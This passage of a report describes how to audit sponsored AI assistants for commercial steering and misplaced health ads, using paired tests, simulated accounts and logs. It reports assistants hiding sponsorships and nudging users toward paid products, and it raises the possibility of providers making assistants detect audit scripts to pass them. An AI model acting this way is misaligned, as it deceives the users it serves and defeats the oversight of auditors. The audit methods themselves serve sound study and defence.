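| **Without the deal: paid form** | 320 | 30 (c) |
| **Without the deal: another form** | 90 (b) | 560 |

The assistant recommends the paid form in 350 of 1,000 cases without the deal and 410 with it, so the deal's effect is (410 − 350)/1,000, or 6 percentage points. This estimates the difference in probabilities that Qiu and Mei use to define commercial influence.

Some of the 90 switches would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to identical questions. If the deal had no effect, chance switches would go in each direction about equally often, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

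(b − c)²/(b + c) = 60²/120 = 30.

Without any steering, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 30 is very strong evidence. The 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way. An auditor who used separate cases for the two conditions would need roughly four times as many for the same margin.

A small test can easily miss the same effect. With 100 pairs, 9 switches towards the sponsor and 3 away from it give a statistic of 3, which is not significant. A provider could run a test of that size and truthfully report that it found no significant steering. Measuring the effect to within one percentage point would take about 4,600 pairs.

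Real assistants may also be noisier than the one in this example. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* ran each of its shopping queries three times on the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Of all the products named in two ChatGPT answers to the same query, on average only 18% appeared in both, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

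If that noise raised b to 230 and c to 170, the effect would still be 6 points, but the statistic would fall to 9 and the margin of error would nearly double. An auditor should therefore also run the version without the deal twice, to measure how often answers switch when nothing commercial has changed.

The paired test can miss two kinds of bias. An average can hide opposite effects, for instance if an assistant steers wealthy patients towards the sponsor and poorer ones away from it, so the auditor should also report results by group. The test also detects only the effect of the factor that the auditor switches. If a provider had trained its model to prefer one maker's products, the preference would appear in both halves of every pair and cancel out. The auditor could look for such a preference by swapping the brand names on two product descriptions and checking whether the recommendation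 follows the name.

### TourMart

An audit design from May 2026 applies the paired test to commissions. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, simulates an online travel agency whose assistant has an instruction to maximise the agency's commission. The assistant writes a message recommending a package of flights and a hotel. A second language model plays the traveller and rates the package for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula turns those ratings into a decision, and the traveller accepts the package when

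(u − p) + m ≥ τB,

where u is what the package is worth to the traveller, p is its price, B is the traveller's budget and τ is the share of that budget the traveller wants to gain from the deal. The term m is the push from the message, which Liu caps at 5% of the budget. The same traveller then reads a plain message that gives only the package, its price, the commission rate and any extras.

For example, a traveller with a $2,000 budget might buy a package only if it is worth at least $100 more than its price. A package worth $1,580 and priced at $1,500 falls $20 short, so the traveller declines it after a neutral message. If the message instead makes the package seem worth $30 more, the traveller buys it.

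Liu compared 143 pairs. The commission-driven message moved 12 decisions towards buying and one away, a net effect of 7.69 percentage points ((12 − 1)/143). Because only 13 decisions switched, Liu used an exact McNemar's test. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.3% of the time. When a different model played the traveller, the effect was 3.50 points and not significant, although a later run with 270 pairs found a significant effect of about 3 points.

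The main weakness is that the travellers who read the messages are simulated, and Liu says the result is not direct evidence about real customers of a booking site. Liu also chose cases close to the traveller's threshold, where a small push can change the decision, so the average effect across all customers would probably be smaller.

The plain message is also not matched for length, and it discloses the commission, so the comparison mixes the effect of sales language with the effect of disclosure. The plain message was not neutral for every reader either. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average fit score was 0.01 from one traveller model and 0.60 from the other.

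More than half of the assistant's messages contained refusals or hedging, which failed one of Liu's own quality checks. Pairing the same data differently produces 409 pairs and a different effect size. The method is therefore more useful than the exact figure of 7.69.

TourMart also holds the package fixed, so it measures how an assistant sells a product but not how it picks one. Someone buying a breast form needs protection from bias in both. An auditor could run one test in which the assistant describes a fixed product and another in which it chooses from the full list.

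### What a health version would need

The Mount Sinai experiment reported by Shryock has already compared answers to clinical questions with and without a drug ad. For a full audit of a shopping assistant, auditors would also have to judge which products suit each patient and measure how much worse off she is when an ad changes the recommendation.

Clinicians would have to make that judgment before the test begins, without knowing who the sponsor is. For breast forms, a surgeon, a breast-care nurse and a trained fitter could mark each option in each case as suitable, unsuitable or unsuitable for now. The options should include a free knitted form and buying nothing, since a sponsored assistant might recommend a purchase to a patient who should wait until they have healed. Where the experts disagree, the auditor can treat both choices as acceptable.

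The cost should be what the patient pays after insurance, over the whole period of use. If each of the 60 net switches in the earlier example cost $200, the total would be $12,000 per 1,000 patients, or an average of $12 per patient. A provider could reasonably call that average small, but a few patients would pay all of it, and the total could keep growing for years if the product were a monthly supplement.

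The auditor should report harmful switches separately. Suppose 12 of the 90 switches towards the sponsor gave women a weighted form before their scars had healed. Savings for other people would not cancel out that harm. Some switches towards the sponsor may help, because the sponsored form is sometimes the better one, and these still count as steering but not as harm.

An auditor should also record how the assistant words its recommendation, because two assistants could name the same breast form equally often while one promotes it much more strongly. In the e-book experiment, persuasion affected readers far more than position did. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

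### Ads where none should appear

A placement rule is simpler to test, because an ad either appears or it doesn't. The auditor holds conversations in which the user clearly discloses a serious illness, then counts the ads.

Suppose the true rate of ads in such conversations is r. The chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that would still be reasonably compatible with seeing no ads:

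r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 conversations produce no ads, the upper bound on the ad rate is therefore about 0.1%. That would rule out the earlier example, in which the software missed 2% of sensitive conversations and a quarter of those showed an ad, because an auditor would expect about 15 ads at that rate. It would not show that the rate is zero, and a rate of 0.1% across 100 million sensitive conversations a week would still mean 100,000 misplaced ads.

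Finding no ads in sensitive conversations also means little if the test accounts rarely see ads anywhere. Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads vary widely. Deda reports them on 26% of commercial prompts, and Evertune's *some brands are way ahead in chatgpt advertising* reports an average of about 13% of responses. The simulated-account audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues found them in about 2.8% of conversations. The next table shows how much the ad rate matters if the software fails to recognise 2% of sensitive conversations and treats them like any others.

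| Share of ordinary conversations with an ad | Expected ads in 3,000 sensitive conversations | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 15.6 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 13% | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 2.8% | 1.7 | 19% |

In the last row, an auditor would have almost a one in five chance of finding no ads even though the software was failing at the same rate. The accounts should therefore also ask matched questions without the disclosure. For example, the auditor might ask which compression sleeve is most comfortable in one conversation, and ask the same question after mentioning a mastectomy in another. If ads appear only in the conversations without the disclosure, the rule is probably working.

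The ad rate depends on the product as well as the disclosure, so the match has to be close. Evertune found that pharmaceutical topics drew less than half as many ads as topics such as cars and hotels. In Deda's data, however, healthcare prompts drew slightly more ads than the average prompt.

The conversations also have to differ from one another. An auditor who ran 30 scripts 100 times each would have 3,000 conversations but only 30 descriptions of illness. If the software either always recognises a script or never does, the upper bound on the share of scripts it misses is nearly 10%.

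Testing an assistant with single questions may not be enough. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns. Some test scripts should therefore mention the illness early and ask about a product much later. Auditors should also record the date of each trial, because OpenAI often revises its ad rules.

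Finding a breach takes much less work than ruling one out. A single ad below a clear account of someone's cancer treatment shows that the rule failed at least once.

### Four ways in

No single way of gathering evidence gives an auditor realism, control and knowledge of the financial arrangements all at once. Most audits of online platforms have to be done from outside. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes this to legal limits and a lack of cooperation from platforms, and notes that outside auditors struggle to build representative samples.

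#### Accounts that pose as patients

Researchers can create accounts, give each a history and record what the assistant shows them. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Their audit with Ro Encarnación used 335 prompts and collected ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online.

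The researchers found no significant link between race and the ads an account received, but they cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question. Lower-income accounts may have received more ads because advertisers targeted them, or because the simulated conversations differed in ways that attracted more ads. A health audit could rule out the second explanation by using the same scripts for every account and changing only whether they include a disclosure of illness.

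Such accounts can also test whether ads influence answers. Deda reports that the advertiser's brand appeared in only 4.44% of the answers above its ads, which is reassuring, but did not compare these with answers that had no ad. The same prompt can bring up an ad in one session and none in the next, so an auditor could compare the two sets of answers. If the brand appeared more often in answers with ads, that would suggest influence but not prove it, because the ad system may have chosen the ad based on a conversation that already mentioned the brand.

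OpenAI's ad-free option for Free users allows a cleaner comparison. An auditor could ask the same questions from two accounts that differ only in whether they show ads. This would test whether the presence of ads changes the answers, but it would not detect a bias that OpenAI had trained into the answers on both accounts.

Outsiders can also pose as advertisers. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) coordinated volunteers who posted 477 automatically generated ads to see how Facebook and Google applied their political ad policies in 2018, and found systematic errors. In a health version, an auditor could submit harmless ads for compression sleeves with different context hints, such as "women worried about swelling after surgery", and record which ones the company accepts. The auditor would withdraw each ad after approval so that no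 patient saw it.

Auditors who use fake accounts take a legal risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often hide that their accounts are fake, because a platform that recognised them might behave differently. Companies usually forbid false identities in their terms of service, so a provider can cite those terms to block an audit it dislikes.

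#### Donated chats

Researchers can also use real conversations donated by volunteers instead of scripted patients. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected about 138,000 conversations from 300 people, after telling them about the risks of donating. The chats contain fears, spelling mistakes and half-finished questions that a scripted patient's would probably lack. They also come from accounts with years of memory.

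A donated chat shows what the assistant said, but not what it would have said without the commercial incentive. It also may not record which ads appeared, so volunteers would need to add screenshots or install software that saves the ads. A study's entry rules can also exclude patients whose chats matter. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which would exclude someone who first opened the app on the day of her diagnosis.

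Privacy is harder to protect than in most research because donated chats can reveal other people's private information as well as the donor's. A husband's chats, for example, may describe his wife's mastectomy in detail. One compromise is for patients and researchers to rewrite a donated question together, remove anything identifying, and use the result as a script for paired tests.

#### Programming interfaces

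An auditor who uses an API can choose the model, write the system prompt and run thousands of pairs cheaply. Most of the sponsorship experiments worked this way. But patients use the app, which can differ considerably from the API.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* measured the gap between the consumer interface and the API by sending each question to both, with the API request following a median of 0.17 seconds after the consumer answer arrived. For ChatGPT, the websites displayed as sources overlapped by 12.0% on average, and 60.9% of the answer pairs had no website in common. The overlap for Gemini was 14.8%. Random variation explains part of this, since two identical requests to ChatGPT's consumer interface overlapped by only 26.0%. But ChatGPT's API also relied more on manufacturers' sites, while its consumer interface relied more on editorial and review sites.

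That difference could matter for a patient, because a manufacturer's page is more likely to contain promotional text. The study covered ordinary physical products, used logged-out sessions in the Netherlands, and compared the two versions' sources but not their product choices. It still gives auditors good reason to repeat any important API result in the app.

#### Internal logs

The provider knows which sellers pay it, how its software classified each conversation and which ads competed for the space. It can also run the best paired test by turning commissions off for a random 5% of users and comparing their recommendations with other users'. The test exposes no patient to extra risk because it only removes commercial pressure. To look for bias in training, an auditor would also need access to the training data or methods, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out.

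Logs also make misplaced ads easier to find. An auditor could draw 10,000 ads at random, rather than search millions of health conversations, and have clinicians judge the conversation above each ad. If 20 of those conversations disclosed a serious illness, 0.2% of the sampled ads were misplaced. The clinicians would have to read private chats, so they should work inside the company's systems, see no names and take away only the totals.

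This route is weak because the provider controls the evidence. An auditor can check the logs by holding some conversations with the assistant from outside, without warning, and then asking the provider for its records of them. If an ad the auditor saw is missing from the log, the rest of the log is suspect.

European law may soon make this possible for ChatGPT. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The designation brings independent audits and gives data access to researchers who study risks to the public, including risks to consumers. But the company pays its auditor, so the auditor has a conflict of interest too. Snyder, writing for the advertising industry, calls for a "clear and verifiable separation" between an assistant's recommendations and what it is paid to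 show.

### How an audit can go wrong

#### Another model does the grading

Reading 10,000 answers is tedious, so researchers usually ask a second language model to label them. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment from its written description, their first attempt contained three errors that produced no warning.

| What went wrong | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The grading model had room for only 64 tokens (short pieces of text) and used them all on hidden reasoning, so every label came back as "unclear". | The rate of sponsored recommendations read 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. |
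| Some models put their answer in a different data field, so the software stored an empty reply. | The rate at which models brought up a sponsored rival came out too low. |
| The grading model saw the tested model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and concluded that the customer had learned of the sponsorship. | The rate of hidden sponsorship read 3%, when the original study found about 96%. |

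All three errors made the models look more loyal than they were. Maier and colleagues found them only because their numbers differed from published ones. The first audit of a new health assistant would have no published numbers for comparison, and a provider that got a flattering result would have little reason to look for mistakes. An auditor should therefore include some replies whose correct labels are known, such as one that openly recommends the sponsor's product, and check that the grader labels them correctly. Publishing the code and every reply would let others look for errors this check missed.

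Model graders are better at some questions than others. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared a model's labels with the researchers' own on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The score was 0.88 for which products an answer recommended, 0.70 for whether it called one the best, and only 0.08 for whether it was an unranked list. The researchers left that last question out of their results. A model can probably count how often an assistant names a breast form, but people should judge whether a reply uses a patient's fear to sell one.

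#### The model changes

Providers update their models often, sometimes without changing the name. That may be why GPT-4o suggested the sponsored flight 45% of the time in the replication, whereas the original study implied about 71%. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the logged-out version of ChatGPT did not show which model was answering.

An auditor can keep an update from skewing a paired test by running both halves within seconds of each other. But the result still describes only the assistant as it was that week. A pass should have an expiry date, and a contract that changes how the provider earns money should trigger a new test even if the model stays the same.

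A provider might also learn to recognise the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An assistant's provider could do something similar if every auditor used the same 30 scripts from the same university network, so some scripts should stay secret.

#### New accounts are nobody in particular

A new test account has no memories or purchases, and no advertiser is targeting it. Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reports that advertisers can use people's phone numbers and email addresses to target ChatGPT ads at them. A patient whose email address is on a pharmacy's customer list could therefore see ads that no test account would receive.

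Auditors can build up some of this history. In a paired test, they might create pairs of accounts with identical histories, then use one account in each pair to tell ChatGPT about a breast cancer diagnosis on Monday. On Tuesday, they ask for comfortable pyjamas from both accounts. If the account with the diagnosis gets more ads for post-surgery nightwear, the illness has affected the selection.

#### Simulated distress

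Audits that use fake patients can affect real people. Amazon's Health AI can hand a user over to a human clinician, so a scripted complaint about a hot, red scar could take a clinician's time away from a real patient. An auditor should end the conversation before the handover or arrange the test with the clinic. Clicking ads can also cost advertisers money, so Pouryousef and colleagues clicked no ad links in their study of shopping tools.

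Ethics boards often do not count a test with fake accounts as research on people. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok ads, had ethics approval anyway. Seeking approval seems wise for health audits too, particularly if the test scripts borrow words from real patients. Those patients should agree to that use and be able to withdraw. Researchers should not ask a woman in treatment to relive her diagnosis to test whether a chatbot tries to sell her a scan.

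### A test for each duty

The seven duties from the mastectomy example need different tests, and outsiders can run most of them with scripted conversations. To test whether an assistant accepts a refusal, for instance, the auditor has a simulated patient say she will think about it, then counts further offers in the reply and in any notifications over the next week. The auditor should set the pass mark beforehand, because it is too easy to decide afterwards that three extra offers in 100 conversations are acceptable.

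Consumer organisations are well suited to run these audits because they already buy products anonymously to test them. Consumer Reports and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab run a joint project, Loyal Agents, on how to make AI agents loyal to the consumers who use them.

The table adds the two broader duties that the paired test and the ad count address.

| Duty | Test | Data needed | Who could run it |
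|---|---|---|---|
| Keep payments out of the recommendation | Paired test with the commission or sponsorship on and off | Both sets of answers, clinicians' ratings, cost to the patient | The provider, or an auditor with inside access |
| Keep ads out of sensitive health conversations | Count ads after a disclosure of illness and after matched questions without one | Screen recordings, dates, account settings | University researchers or consumer groups |
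| Ask about needs before naming a product | Leave out a fact that changes the right answer, and count replies that recommend something without asking for it | Scripts with one missing fact | Any outsider |
| Mention a cheaper or free option | Use cases in which clinicians consider a free item suitable | Clinicians' lists, current prices | Patient groups working with clinicians |
| Mention insurance | Use cases in which a plan would cover the product | Coverage rules for each country and type of plan | Consumer groups or insurance advisers |
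| Say who pays | Compare the assistant's disclosures with the provider's actual deals | Saved replies, contracts, payment records | A regulator, although outsiders can check some affiliate links |
| Avoid using distress to sell | Add a distressing remark to one conversation in each pair and compare the sales pitches | Full replies, and human graders who do not know the purpose of the test | University researchers with ethics approval |
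| Accept a refusal | Decline an offer and count further attempts | Full chats and a week of notifications | Any outsider |
| Refer to a clinician when needed | Add a warning sign, such as hot, red skin near a scar, and compare with a case that has none | Clinicians' judgment of urgency, a list of clinics the provider owns | Hospital or university researchers |
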